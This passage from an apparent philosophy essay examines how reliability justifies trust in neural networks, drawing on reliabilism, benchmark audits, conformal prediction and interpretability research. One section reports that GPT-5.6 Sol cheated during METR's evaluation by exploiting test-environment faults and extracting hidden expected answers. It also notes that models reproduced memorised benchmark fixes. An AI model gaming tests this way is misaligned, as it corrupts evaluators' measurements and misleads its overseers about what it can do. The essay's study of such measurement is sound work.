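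Duede concludes that trust in neural networks belongs to a new category, for which researchers are developing new methods by experimenting on the networks themselves. Whether the category is new depends partly on how finely we divide the old ones, since people also tested thermometers and telescopes before they could explain them. In practice, a thermometer's track record extends further than a network's. A few careful tests of a thermometer support confidence over a whole range of temperatures, but nobody yet has a similarly general way to determine the range in which a network can be trusted.

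### Whether reliability is enough without evidence of it

A strict reliabilist could say that scientists don't need evidence that a network is reliable, because its outputs are justified if it is in fact reliable. BonJour's case of Norman, a reliable clairvoyant who has no reason to think he is reliable, is a problem for this answer.

The reply about mental lists concerns only how people attribute justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a different reply from Jack Lyons, who thinks reliability is not sufficient for justification. In his view, a belief that doesn't rest on inference must also come from a "primal system". Such a system develops through a combination of learning and innate constraints, and its outputs don't result from reasoning the person can introspect. Eyesight is a primal system, but Norman's clairvoyance is not if, as Lyons thinks the story suggests,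 he acquired it suddenly, for example from radioactive waste.

This reply depends on how Norman got his clairvoyance, which BonJour didn't specify. If Norman had been born with a weak form of clairvoyance that improved with experience, Lyons's condition would no longer rule out his belief, though many people would probably still think it unjustified. A trained network seems to fit the condition better than the suddenly clairvoyant Norman does, since it develops through learning within the constraints of its design. If we extended the theory to networks, a reliable network might therefore satisfy it even if nobody had ever tested the network.

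Goldman suggested in 1986 that Norman's belief starts out justified but something defeats the justification. On his earlier account of defeat, this happens when the believer could have used another reliable process that would have led them to give up the belief. Presumably, Norman could have reflected that he had no evidence of any clairvoyant power. Critics object that this account has trouble with cases where further evidence cancels the defeater. *Norman and Truetemp Revisited Reliabilistically* (2016) argues that several reliabilist replies fail and proposes another account of defeat, based on properly functioning mechanisms that monitor a person's own thinking.

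Wallis's *Internalism and Irrationality* criticizes examples like BonJour's for assuming that we can easily separate a person's point of view from the psychological processes that produce their beliefs. Even if this criticism works for Norman, it does not help someone who relies on a neural network, because the network's processing takes place outside that person's mind and is already separate from their point of view.

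Suppose Norman starts to write down each belief his clairvoyance gives him about the President's location and checks it against the next day's newspapers. After 300 checks without an error, he can put the error rate at no more than about 1 per cent. He still has no idea how his clairvoyance works, but this track record gives him a good reason to trust it, so BonJour's objection no longer applies. Now suppose two hospitals use the same network to read X-rays, and it is equally reliable in both. If one chose it after studying its test results and the other because of an advertisement, only the first has a good reason to rely on it. So we can accept BonJour's verdict on Norman without concluding that anyone has to look inside a network before trusting it.

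### The single judgments behind a score

Norman's notebook is useful only because the newspapers don't get their information from him. The philosopher Jonathan Vogel describes a driver, Roxanne, who has no evidence that her fuel gauge works. When it reads "full", she believes the tank is full and notes that the gauge was right. After doing this many times, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. If the gauge works, each step seems to come from a reliable process. But she has learned nothing about its reliability, because her method could never have shown it to be wrong.

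Developers would repeat Roxanne's mistake if they used the classifier's own outputs as the correct labels, since it would then score 100 per cent. They need labels from another source, and someone has to judge each photograph or trust a method for labelling it.

Errors in these judgments remain in a large sample. Suppose a classifier that sorts photographs into "dog" and "not dog" is right 95 per cent of the time, and 3 per cent of the labels in the test set are wrong, independently of the classifier's own errors. The classifier matches the label when both are right or both are wrong, so its expected score is 0.95 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.03, or 92.3 per cent. With 1,000 photographs, a score of 92.3 per cent gives an interval of about 90.6 to 94.0 per cent, which does not contain the true accuracy. More photographs would only narrow the interval around the wrong figure. Even a perfect classifier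 would have an expected score of only 97 per cent.

Such errors can be much more common when a correct answer is harder to recognize than a dog. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. A model receives the existing code and a description of a fault, and must write a fix. A program then runs tests the model has not seen and counts the problem as solved only if the new code passes all of them. Three software engineers reviewed each problem before it was included.

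OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the problems, in which at least six engineers examined each one. The audit found that at least 59.4 per cent had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions, although its detailed results also count faults in the problem descriptions. In one case, the tests required a function name that the description never mentioned. In another, the description covered one fault, but the tests checked whether three had been repaired.

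The auditors chose these problems because OpenAI's model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. They are not a random sample, so the figure of 59.4 per cent does not apply to all 500. Still, about 82 problems, or 16.4 per cent of the whole set, were flawed. By comparison, sampling error on a score of 80.9 per cent, the best at the time, is only about 3.4 points in either direction.

Flawed tests make scores too low, but the audit also found that remembered answers may make them too high. The problems and their solutions are public, and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could reproduce details of some of them, including the exact repair in some cases. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors had considered almost impossible. In one of them, its written reasoning included information from the software's later release notes about an option that the tests required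 but the description did not. A score that combines unfair failures with remembered answers doesn't measure how well a model would repair unfamiliar code.

OpenAI has an interest in how people rank its models, but Epoch AI, a research organization that runs the same test, also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. OpenAI at first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later withdrew that recommendation and estimated that about 30 per cent of SWE-bench Pro's 731 tasks were broken. Reviewers assisted by AI agents had found 200 broken tasks, while a separate group of software engineers had found 249. The engineers were especially likely to report tests that checked too little and so let incomplete repairs pass. Both groups judged tasks one at a time, and their totals differ by almost 7 per cent of the benchmark.

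### How to count a run that cheats

Assessors sometimes agree about what happened but still have to decide how to count it. METR (2026), which tests AI models, tried to measure the "50 per cent time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is how long people take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

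In some runs, the model exploited faults in the test environment or used methods that the task did not allow. For example, it extracted hidden code that specified the expected answer. METR calculated the result in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
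| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

METR's standard practice is to count these runs as failures, but it did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The confidence intervals don't include the uncertainty about how to count these runs, because METR had to choose a method before calculating each interval. The second estimate lies outside the first interval, although both come from the same set of runs.

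Counting the runs as failures measures how often the model completes a task by permitted means, while counting them as successes measures how often it can get a passing score by any means. Neither count shows whether the model could have solved those tasks honestly if it had tried. Leaving the runs out avoids this problem, but doing so removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR instead judged the model's abilities from its results on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, and concluded that it was probably not far ahead of the best existing models. This is close to what Durán would have assessors do when a single measure fails.

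The runs also suggest that assessors can't always measure a network's reliability without judging how it reached its answers. They could with the photographs, where "dog" is right or wrong however the classifier arrived at it. But a program that passes its tests because the model found the hidden answer may look just like one that passes because the model solved the problem. METR had to examine how the model had obtained a result before deciding whether to count it.

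## From average reliability to the particular case

A test that counts every run correctly still produces an average, which may not match the network's reliability in any particular case. Suppose a network identifies birds in photographs. It correctly labels 99 per cent of the photographs of adult birds, which make up nine tenths of its inputs, but only 9 per cent of the photographs of chicks, which make up the rest. Its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.9, or 90 per cent. A larger test would reduce the sampling error in this figure but would not make it a better guide to any single photograph. Someone who relies on the figure will trust the network slightly too little about adults and far too much about chicks.

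### The generality problem

Process reliabilism faces the same difficulty with every belief. Only a type of process has a truth ratio, but each use of a process belongs to many types. When the network labels a photograph of a duckling at dusk, that use is an instance of labelling birds, labelling chicks, labelling ducklings and labelling ducklings at dusk. The network's accuracy might be 90 per cent for birds, 9 per cent for chicks and 60 per cent for ducklings. The narrowest type contains only this one use, so its truth ratio is 100 per cent if the label is true and 0 per cent if it is false. If we judged reliability by that type, "reliable" would just mean "true". The generality problem is to find a principled way of deciding which type to use.

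In 2022, the philosopher Stefan Buijsman pointed out that even after settling on a type, a reliabilist must decide which of its uses go into the ratio. The usual assumption is that all of them do. Buijsman tests this assumption with the case of a person who cannot see a picture and believes what an image classifier outputs about it. He argues that almost every classifier is unreliable over all the inputs it could receive, but that people can still get justified beliefs from some classifiers. If both claims are true, the reliability that matters for justification must cover a smaller range of inputs.

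He gives several reasons for the first claim. Many possible images are meaningless, like static, and a classifier with no label for "none of these" must mislabel them. Changing a single pixel can sometimes change a label. A system can also become unreliable because the world changes. Sudden purchases of garden equipment, for instance, stopped being a good sign of fraud when the COVID-19 pandemic began.

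Buijsman's most striking evidence concerns realistic pictures of familiar objects. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) used computer models of 30 objects, 20 of them vehicles and the rest street items such as traffic lights. They rotated and moved each object at random and had Inception-v3, an image classifier from Google, label the resulting pictures. For the median object, the classifier labelled only 3.09 per cent of the pictures correctly. Buijsman relies on this figure when he states that the classifier got 97 per cent of possible vehicle poses wrong.

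In this test, an upside-down bus was as likely as an upright one, and some objects were far from the camera. From 36 ordinary viewpoints per object, Inception-v3 was right 83 per cent of the time. The test therefore supports Buijsman's claim about possible inputs, but it does not show how often the classifier would fail on a real road.

Some later networks do much better. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) had people and networks choose between two labels for each picture, so guessing would score 50 per cent. On rotated objects, people with unlimited time scored 98.9 per cent and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 97.7 per cent. The best of five networks that process only images scored 70.1 per cent.

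Newer networks still have weak regions, sometimes in unexpected places. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, gave nine open models multiple-choice questions about pictures and then distorted the pictures in 133 ways. The models scored between 85 and 91 per cent on the original pictures. Making the pictures much darker lowered the average score by 1.6 points, but a mild blur, like the view through textured glass, lowered it by 8.1 points. The worst distortion for one model cut its score from 88.4 to 54.5 per cent.

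### Whether a different type would help

A defender of the usual assumption could accept this evidence but define the process type more narrowly. "Believing the network about birds" may be too broad, while "believing the network about adult birds" is reliable over all its uses. Buijsman replies that most existing accounts of process types do not separate these cases for a person who sees only the output.

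Juan Comesaña identifies a type by the belief and the evidence on which the person bases it. Someone who learns from the network that a picture shows a robin has the same evidence whether the bird is an adult or a chick, so both cases fall under one type. If the person knew that the picture showed a chick, the evidence and the type would both be different. This is a sensible way to judge the user, but it helps less in judging the network, because the network's error rate on chicks is the same whatever the user knows.

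Jack Lyons identifies a type of process by its algorithm and parameters. Two uses belong to the same type if they follow the same steps with the same parameter values, and a factor counts as a parameter only if it makes a systematic difference to the processing. The network does the same arithmetic on every photograph, and the user accepts every output in the same way, so all the photographs again fall under one type. But this result depends on describing the network by its arithmetic. If the network recognized adults by their plumage and chicks by the nest around them, a higher-level description might distinguish two algorithms. An assessor would have to look beyond the network's accuracy to discover them.

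James Beebe allows narrower types. He divides a type by every statistically relevant factor, meaning any factor that changes the probability of a true output, until none is left. This would separate chicks from adults. But Julien Dutant and Erik Olsson object that the division continues until each type's outputs are all true or all false. If the network is right about some ducklings at dusk and wrong about others, some further factor will distinguish them, and the type will be divided again.

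Henderson and Horgan, who proposed iceberg epistemology, instead widen the range and ask how reliable a process would be across many possible worlds, which they call transglobal reliability. They imagine a region full of fake barns, where every yellow building happens to be a real barn. Athena has long experience of barns but mistakes many of the fakes for real ones. Fortuna saw her first barn yesterday, a yellow one, and now takes every yellow building for a barn. Fortuna does better in this region, yet Henderson and Horgan consider Athena's beliefs justified and Fortuna's unjustified, because only Athena's method would work across a wide range of worlds.

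Their verdict on Fortuna is convincing but may have a better explanation. Peter Graham objects that some good ways of perceiving work only in a narrow environment. Certain birds, for example, recognize mates by beak colour alone. He thinks Fortuna's beliefs are unjustified because her method works only by luck, whereas natural selection fitted the birds' method to their surroundings. Trained networks resemble the birds because training fits them to one source of data, and few would pass a test that covered many possible worlds.

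### Measuring reliability over similar cases

Buijsman adopts Graham's requirement that a process be reliable for a reason other than luck, and adds that assessors should measure its reliability over cases with similar inputs and similar outputs. As an example, he cites research that found programs that infer gender from photographs of faces were about 99 per cent accurate for white men but only 65.3 per cent accurate for the group with the worst results. On his account, such a program can justify a belief about a photograph of a white man but not about one of someone in the other group.

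Lyons gives a counterexample to local ranges. Suppose someone multiplies numbers by adding them. This gives the right answer for 2 × 2, but for no other pair of positive whole numbers. If the range contained only that problem, the method would be perfectly reliable. Buijsman answers that the range must have a reasonable size and that assessors must choose it by how similar the problems are, not by where the method succeeds. The range would then include problems such as 2 × 3 and 3 × 3, which the method gets wrong.

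He leaves open how large the range should be and exactly how to measure similarity. The choice of measure matters because an assessor who judged similarity by eye could include inputs on which the network is much less reliable. To most people, a slightly blurred picture probably looks closer to the original than a very dark one, but the blur did more harm in the test by Saxena and colleagues.

A narrower range of test cases is more relevant to the particular case but usually provides less evidence. If the developers of the bird network find 20 test photographs similar to the one at hand, and the network labelled all 20 correctly, its error rate on such photographs could still be as high as 14 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. A perfect score on 1,000 assorted photographs would lower that limit to about 0.3 per cent, but the lower limit would apply only to the average error rate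 across all the kinds of photograph in the mix.

Buijsman's condition on outputs also, oddly, counts errors that the person receiving an output can already rule out. When a classifier outputs "hammer", he would count both the pictures it labels "hammer" and the pictures of hammers it misses. Suppose it labels 60 pictures "hammer", of which 57 show hammers, and misses another 43 hammers. It is right on 57 of these 103 pictures, or 55 per cent. But someone who has just received the output "hammer" knows that their picture is not one of the misses, so the relevant figure for them is 57 out of 60, or 95 per cent.

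### Knowledge and near misses

Some philosophers require more than reliability, even reliability over similar cases. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, argues that people should trust a network only if they are in a position to know that its outputs are correct. Someone who happens to read the right time from a broken clock has a justified true belief but doesn't know the time, because a minute later the same method would have led to a false belief. Vandenburgh therefore adds a condition called safety, which requires that the belief also be true in similar situations where the person forms it.

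His main example is a network that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Its developers took the X-rays of infected patients from one collection and those of uninfected patients from another. The network learned differences between the collections, such as the amount of space above the patient's shoulders. It might still be right most of the time, but a correct diagnosis could easily have been wrong if the patient had stood differently. A program can also be highly accurate without detecting the disease at all. If 2 per cent of patients have a disease, a program that never reports it is right 98 per cent of the time.

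Safety depends on the setting as well as the network. A detector that mistakes SARS for COVID-19 may provide knowledge in a hospital with almost no SARS patients, but it doesn't in a hospital with many, even when the patient has COVID-19.

Vandenburgh's condition requires only that attacks with doctored images be unlikely where people use the network, not that the network withstand every such image. An output can also be safe despite an irrelevant influence. Suppose x and y can each be 0 or 1, and a program reports that x is 1 if x + 0.3xy is greater than 0.5. Here y can change the sum but never the answer, and the program is always right.

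Vandenburgh's case for requiring knowledge relies on the disputed premise that people should believe or act on something only if they know it. A doctor who orders another test because a network estimates a 30 per cent risk needs only an accurate probability, not knowledge that the patient is ill. The requirement is more plausible when people treat an output as settling the question.

Safety also needs a measure of similarity, and Vandenburgh explains why comparing pixels does not provide one. Moving a patient by a few centimetres can change many pixels but hardly changes the situation. If a hacker made a healthy patient's X-ray identical to an infected patient's, the two situations would differ drastically even though the images matched.

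### What statistics can guarantee for one case

Statisticians have studied a precise version of the step from an average to a single case. Conformal prediction gives each output a set of possible answers that contains the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90 per cent. The set might be "robin or thrush" for a classifier, and is usually an interval for a predicted quantity.

Barber, Candès and colleagues describe a simple version in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019). Suppose developers have trained a network to predict how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. They test it on 19 patients whose data they kept out of training, and list the sizes of its errors from smallest to largest. If the 18th error on the list is 4 units, they report a range for each new patient of the network's prediction plus or minus 4 units.

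This works because the error for a new patient from the same source is equally likely to have any place in a ranking of all 20 errors. It therefore has an 18/20, or 90 per cent, chance of being among the smallest 18. The developers don't have to understand the network or know how patients' responses vary.

The guarantee concerns average coverage, the probability that the set contains the truth for a randomly drawn case. Case-conditional coverage is the same probability for cases with one particular input, such as patients with exactly the same age, history and symptoms. If X is the input, Y the true answer, C(X) the set and α the permitted error rate, the two requirements are:

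- Average coverage: P(Y is in C(X)) ≥ 1 − α.
- Case-conditional coverage: P(Y is in C(X), given X = x) ≥ 1 − α for almost every input x.

Barber and colleagues point out that a doctor's predictions could have 95 per cent average coverage and still be wrong for every patient under 25. This would happen if 5 per cent of the patients were under 25 and the predictions were always right for the others.

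An average error rate does limit how many cases can be this bad. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) derives limits of this kind, partly from Markov's inequality. If the average error rate is 5 per cent, at most a tenth of inputs can have an error rate of 50 per cent or higher, since a larger share would push the average above 5 per cent. Similarly, a bird network with an average error rate of 10 per cent can have an error rate of 91 per cent or higher on at most 11 per cent of photographs. The chicks, at 10 per cent of photographs, come close to this limit, but nobody could identify them as the problem from the average alone.

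Without assumptions about the distribution of the data, no useful method can guarantee case-conditional coverage. Vladimir Vovk in 2012, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014, proved that the intervals of any method with such a guarantee would have infinite expected length at almost every input, except inputs that have a positive probability of recurring exactly. When inputs include finely measured quantities, no two patients match exactly, so the data cannot rule out that people with a given patient's exact measurements respond differently from everyone else. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) derives the same impossibility in a new way.

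A weaker goal is to guarantee 95 per cent coverage in every group that contains at least a tenth of the patients. Developers could achieve this by raising average coverage to 99.5 per cent. Errors would then affect 0.5 per cent of patients, and even if they all fell in one such group, its error rate would be at most 5 per cent. But the intervals would be very wide, and Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better for all such groups at once.

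If developers choose the groups in advance, for example by grouping patients who are similar on some measure, a modified method can guarantee coverage within each sufficiently large group. The intervals may have to be wider if the collection of groups is very varied. Buijsman proposes something close to this. Someone must choose the measure of similarity without knowing where the network fails, and coverage within a group is still an average over its members.

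The alternative is to assume something about the data. According to *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026), a useful case-conditional method must either do this or settle for a guarantee that holds only in the limit of unlimited data. If the pattern of outcomes changes smoothly with the inputs, cases with similar inputs provide evidence about the present one. In one such method, the error in coverage shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n / n)^(s/(2s + d)), where n is the number of cases, d the number of input features and s a measure of smoothness. With a million cases and s = 1, this expression is about 0.06 for two features but about 0.9 for a hundred, which is far fewer than the many thousands of pixels in a photograph.

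The same limit applies to language models. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) notes that the standard guarantee averages over prompts, and it aims instead for coverage that accounts for chosen features of a prompt.

### Confidence scores and nearby examples

Assessors can still look for signs that a particular output is doubtful. Many classifiers give each label a confidence score between 0 and 1. In the experiment by Alcorn and colleagues, the typical score was 0.41 when the classifier was right and 0.21 when it was wrong, so a low score was some evidence of an error. But errors with scores of 0.7 or more occurred throughout the range of poses.

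Developers can calibrate the scores to match how often the outputs are right, but only on average across outputs with the same score. If the bird network labeled 90% of photographs correctly and gave every photograph a score of 0.9, its scores would be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling which labels to doubt.

Another method looks for similar training examples. Virani, Iyer and Yang (2020), in *Justification-Based Reliability in Machine Learning*, search for examples within a certain distance of the new input, comparing both the inputs themselves and the activation patterns they produce in hidden layers. They then compare the labels of these neighbours with the network's output:

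- "I know" means that all the neighbours have the label that the network gave.
- "I may know" means that some neighbours have that label and others have different ones.
- "I don't know" means that none of the neighbours has that label, or that the input has no neighbours in at least one of the layers compared.

If the chosen distance is very small, no input has neighbours, so every verdict is "I don't know". If it is very large, every input has neighbours with every label, so every verdict is "I may know". Virani and colleagues choose the distance that produces the most "I know" verdicts on a separate set of examples.

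This could help with the bird network if its training set contained few chicks, because a photograph of a chick might then have no neighbours. It could fail with the COVID-19 detector. An X-ray with a certain amount of space above the shoulders may produce activations like those from infected patients' X-rays in the training set, and the verdict would then be "I know" for the wrong reason. To find out how reliable an "I know" verdict is, an assessor would have to count how often outputs with that verdict are right, which is another track record.

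### Overriding a reliable rule

Someone who doubts a particular output may want to replace it with their own judgment. Bishop and Trout warn against doing this often. They report that people who see a reliable statistical rule's prediction and can override it usually do worse than the rule alone.

Overriding a rule can lower accuracy even when the person doing it has some skill at spotting errors. Suppose a rule makes 1,000 yes-or-no predictions and gets 800 right, and a person reverses 200 of them. If the person chooses these at random, they will correct about 40 errors and spoil about 160 correct predictions, which lowers the accuracy from 80 to 68 per cent. If they are twice as good as chance at finding errors, they will correct about 80 and spoil about 120, and the accuracy will still fall to 76 per cent. Overriding raises accuracy only if more than half of the reversed predictions were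 wrong.

Bishop and Trout allow an exception for decisive special information. In an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. The formula doesn't account for broken legs, and his is enough to reject the prediction. But people tend to see such exceptions too often, treating ordinary considerations as equally decisive.

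This is a good reason to distrust hunches about single cases, but it doesn't require anyone to rely on the overall average. Tests have shown that 91 per cent of the bird network's labels for chicks are wrong, so a person who ignores those labels is applying a better-informed statistical rule. People can depart from an average by using local track records or by judging case by case, and the evidence that Bishop and Trout discuss counts mainly against judging case by case.

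### Contesting one decision

People subject to an automated decision often have information that the system's developers lack. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) distinguish justifying a model from contesting a single decision. Justification concerns the model's use for a whole population. Its epistemic side rests on the model's track record, and developers and the authorities that use the model must show that it is reliable. They define contestability as providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision about them be revoked. When contesting a decision, the person affected has to find the error.

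In one of their examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, has a high risk of chronic fatigue. He receives a counterfactual explanation, a statement of how a different input would have changed the output: if he were not vegan, the model would not have put him at high risk. Vegan diets tend to contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron. If the model is 95 per cent accurate, he has to argue that his case is probably among the 5 per cent it gets wrong.

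The example is harder than Huang and Grote suggest, because thalassaemia can itself cause anaemia and fatigue. Yaojun's diagnosis undermines the link between his diet and the prediction, but it doesn't show that the prediction is false, as the broken leg does for the formula's conclusion. It still gives the hospital a good reason to look at his case again.

A person can also have grounds to challenge a decision when the model has worked exactly as intended. Aisha applies for a mortgage, and the bank's system rejects her because its record of her debts is out of date. The model's accuracy on correct records is irrelevant to her complaint, and the easiest remedy is to ask her to check the record. A job applicant might learn that an employer's system would have offered him an interview if he had been white. He can contest the decision on that ground even if the system performs equally well for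 every racial group.

A single counterfactual explanation may not reveal such a problem. A system might reject a woman who is not white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if both were. To rule out discrimination, she would have to check every combination of the features the system should not use. Three such features, each with one alternative value, give 7 combinations to check, and ten give 1,023. Huang and Grote propose letting people test a limited number of their own "what if" questions on the model, with help from a case worker who knows the subject and the law.

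They also distinguish the evidence needed to start a review from the evidence needed to overturn a decision, and their account of contestability requires only the first. This reduces the conflict with Bishop and Trout's warning. If reviewers reversed a reliable model's decision whenever someone raised a plausible doubt, they would probably make more errors than the model. In a review, the reviewer can check the record or order a blood test while the decision stands, and wait for decisive information before changing it.

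## What the internal structure of a network adds to its track record

A reviewer who reconsiders a model's decision can check the record or order a blood test, but neither shows how the model reached its output. Finding that out requires looking inside the network. Researchers study how a whole network organizes its inputs, and they also trace the computation behind a single output.

Sometimes a network's design alone shows what it cannot do. Krieger discusses the perceptron, an early neural network developed by Frank Rosenblatt. Rosenblatt proved that if a perceptron can represent a solution to a classification task, training will find one in finite time. But in 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that perceptrons cannot represent solutions to many ordinary tasks.

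Suppose a single unit must switch on when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It has weights w₁ and w₂, and it switches on when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold t. It must stay off when both inputs are 0, so t cannot be negative. It must switch on for either input alone, so w₁ and w₂ must each exceed t. But then w₁ + w₂ also exceeds t, and the unit wrongly switches on when both inputs are 1. This proof covers every choice of weights, which no series of tests could do. It doesn't show how well a trained network performs the tasks its design allows.

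### Similarity spaces

Churchland wants a reliabilism without beliefs or truth, so he looks for success in how a network organizes its inputs. Guarini and colleagues explain his proposal with a network that has one hidden layer. Each input produces an activation in each hidden unit, and we can treat these activations as the coordinates of a point. With two hidden units, three faces might produce the points (0.1, 0.2), (0.2, 0.2) and (0.9, 0.8). The first two points are 0.1 apart, while the first and third are √(0.8² + 0.6²) = 1 apart. In this sense, the network represents the first two faces as similar and the third as different.

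Churchland compares a network's space of activation patterns to a street map. A map is accurate if its distances match distances on the ground, and a network has "representational success" if the distances between its activation patterns match similarities in the world. He calls a network reliable if the mechanism that produces its patterns generally gives it representational success.

Churchland's standard applies to many activation patterns at once, because one pattern cannot be successful by itself, just as one dot cannot make a map accurate. Coherence in ECHO similarly belongs to a whole settled state, but Churchland's standard also requires a match with the world. Even so, an assessor cannot use it to judge a single output on its own.

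### Two networks that sort the same faces

Guarini and colleagues tested the proposal by training networks to classify photographs of faces as male or female. They started with 101 images and had 89 left after some files became corrupted. Each image had 64 × 91 pixels, so each network had 5,824 input units. Each network also had 60 hidden units and one output unit. An output above 0.5 meant "male", and one below 0.5 meant "female".

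The researchers trained one network on 44 randomly chosen images and tested it on the other 45, then did the reverse with a second network. Both were right about 89 per cent of the time on new faces. To compare the networks' internal organization, the researchers paired each face with its nearest neighbour, averaged each pair, paired each average with its nearest neighbour, and so on. The resulting diagrams overlapped but differed in important ways.

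Such differences can arise even when both networks learn from the same photographs. The researchers also trained two networks on all 89 images, starting from different random weights. Both classified every image correctly, but their diagrams still differed.

Guarini and colleagues conclude that we can know a network is reliable before we know anything about its structure. If one network classified faces very badly and another very well, we would call only the second reliable, without measuring any internal distances. Likewise, people who don't know how a two-year-old represents faces still say that she can tell boys from girls. So reliability can't mean representational success.

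The experiment is small. An accuracy of 89 per cent on 45 faces means about 40 correct answers, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 80 to 98 per cent. The first two networks could therefore differ considerably in true accuracy. The other two got their perfect scores on the images they were trained on. The diagrams may also exaggerate the differences, since a small change in one distance can change which faces pair up first. But the conclusion about reliability hardly depends on these details, because it requires only that someone can count a network's correct answers without measuring its internal distances.

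Churchland's proposal also requires a way to measure distance, and there are several. Suppose one face is at (0, 0), a second at (0.3, 0.3) and a third at (0.5, 0). In a straight line, the second face is closer to the first, at 0.42 against 0.5. If we instead add the differences along each axis, the third face is closer, at 0.5 against 0.6. A taxi driver in a city with a grid of streets would use the second measure, but it isn't clear which distances matter for faces. Whether the network has representational success may therefore depend on the measure, while its accuracy stays the same.

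### What the structure can explain

A defender of Churchland could accept this and reply that structure explains reliability even if it doesn't define it. We would first establish that a network is reliable, then use its structure to explain why. Guarini and colleagues allow for this reply but think it establishes less than the comparison with a street map implies. If a map shows an exit 10 kilometres away when it is only 100 metres away, the driver will probably miss it, so a good map must preserve one particular set of distances. But if many sets of similarities allow a network to classify faces equally well, we can say only that the network captured one of them.

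Still, it matters which features a network relies on, as it did for the networks that recognized dogs by their shape or by the grass. If an assessor knew that one face network relied mainly on hair length and another on the shape of the jaw, they could predict that the two would probably perform differently on women with short hair, and collect photographs to test this. Being able to make such predictions is a better reason to study structure than the one Churchland's definition provides.

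### A network that adds by turning angles

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues recovered a complete algorithm from a small network trained to do modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Seven hours after 8 o'clock is 3 o'clock, because the count starts again after 12. The network did the same with 113 numbers instead of 12.

The researchers found that the network represents numbers by the sines and cosines of angles, and combines them using formulas such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 8 and 7 become 240 and 210 degrees. They add up to 450 degrees, which is the same direction as 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock. The algorithm then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and this total. The answer 3 scores 1, the answer 4 scores 0.87, and the answer 9, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

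With 113 numbers, neighbouring answers are about 3.2 degrees apart, so the correct answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998. The network avoids these near ties by adding scores from several versions of the calculation, each multiplying the angles by a different whole number. A wrong answer that scores well in one version usually scores badly in another.

The result comes close to the classical order, because the formula for cos(x + y) holds for all angles and an assessor can therefore prove the algorithm correct for every pair of numbers. The remaining question is how closely the network follows the algorithm. Nobody needs the proof to establish reliability here, since a computer can test all 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. The example is more important as evidence that training can produce an algorithm that people can state and prove correct. Most tasks people give to networks, such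 as recognizing a dog, have no known algorithm to compare the network with.

### Tracing a two-step answer

Researchers have since traced parts of much larger networks. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's language models. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

Many units in such a model respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a "replacement model" that approximates the original with 30 million features, many of which represent recognizable concepts. *Circuit Tracing* describes the method in detail. For a given prompt, the researchers draw an attribution graph, in which each node is a feature and each link shows how one feature affects another. They remove the nodes and links that contribute little, then group features with related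 meanings by hand.

One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model correctly completed with "Austin". The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas. It might also have memorized a connection between Dallas and Austin. The graph showed both. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin", and a direct link also ran from Dallas to Austin.

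A graph of the replacement model is only a hypothesis about the original, so the researchers tested it by changing activations in Claude itself:

- When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active, and the model named other state capitals.
- When they suppressed the features that promote naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.
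- When they suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

The last result is the best evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step. An earlier study by Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, used prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". It looked separately for signs that a model had identified the singer as Stevie Wonder and signs that the model had used what it knew about his mother, and took the two together as an indication of two-step reasoning. But both signs could appear without the first step leading to the second, whereas changing Texas to California tests that connection directly.

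Suppressing a feature may put the model into a state that it would never reach by itself, because Lindsey and colleagues set the feature to a negative multiple of its original value rather than to zero. They also warn that some effects on other features follow automatically from how they carry out the intervention, so they give most weight to changes in the model's final output.

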